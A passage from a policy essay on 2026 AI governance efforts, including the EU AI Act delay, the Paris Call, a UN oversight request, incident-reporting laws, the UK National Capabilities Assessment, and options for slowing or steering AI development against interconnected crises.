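Few of the year's main decisions concerned interactions. The European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, through an amendment that took effect in July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay gives companies and regulators more time to prepare, which could help if they would otherwise have prepared badly. But if AI's cyber capability keeps doubling every 4.7 to 8 months, it will be roughly 4 to 11 times greater in December 2027 than it was in July 2026. The duties also mostly concern the safety of individual systems, so they would do little about a failure that spread from banks to hospitals.

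The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security comes a little closer. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it in November. The signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents, which could be useful when many institutions rely on the same model. A bank that learned of a flaw from a hospital's accident might switch the model off before the flaw damaged the bank too. However, the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

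Later that month, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That would be quick for diplomacy but still slow compared with the pace of AI. A global body would be well placed to study how a failure in one country's AI systems could harm another's banks or food supply. But so far Guterres has only made a request, and countries could easily agree on a framework that treats each danger separately.

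Laws that require companies to report serious incidents have a different weakness. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's will follow in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such laws assume the government can use a report, for example to find the cause and contain the damage. More reports could even add to officials' load if they lack the staff to respond.

Of these efforts, the UK's National Capabilities Assessment may be the most relevant to interactions, although AI is not its main subject. In 2026 it examined all 23 of the government's response capabilities. Many emergencies draw on the same capabilities, so an assessment of this kind could show where two crises would compete for the same people. An earlier official review also urged the government to pay closer attention to how risks depend on one another. But the UK's risk register treats AI as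 a chronic problem rather than a possible sudden emergency. No single body is responsible for working out what AI crises would demand of different departments.

### Slowing or steering AI itself

Governments could also act on the driver without knowing how the crises are connected. In the simple model of two linked crises, halving a shared driver's contribution to both would halve the harm it causes, however strong the links were. But slowing AI would also delay useful tools such as machine-written proofs, and it would be hard to arrange. Mengesha and colleagues note that Anthropic's safety policy now makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals. One company couldn't do much alone in any case. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI, after testing OpenAI's model, concluded that recent gains in cyber capability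 were not limited to one family of models. Steering AI requires less agreement than slowing it. A company can keep safeguards on its public models and give trusted defenders fuller access to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. But this helps only for a while, because attackers in 2026 were already using cheap open models, and developers can't withdraw such models or enforce safeguards on them once people have downloaded them.
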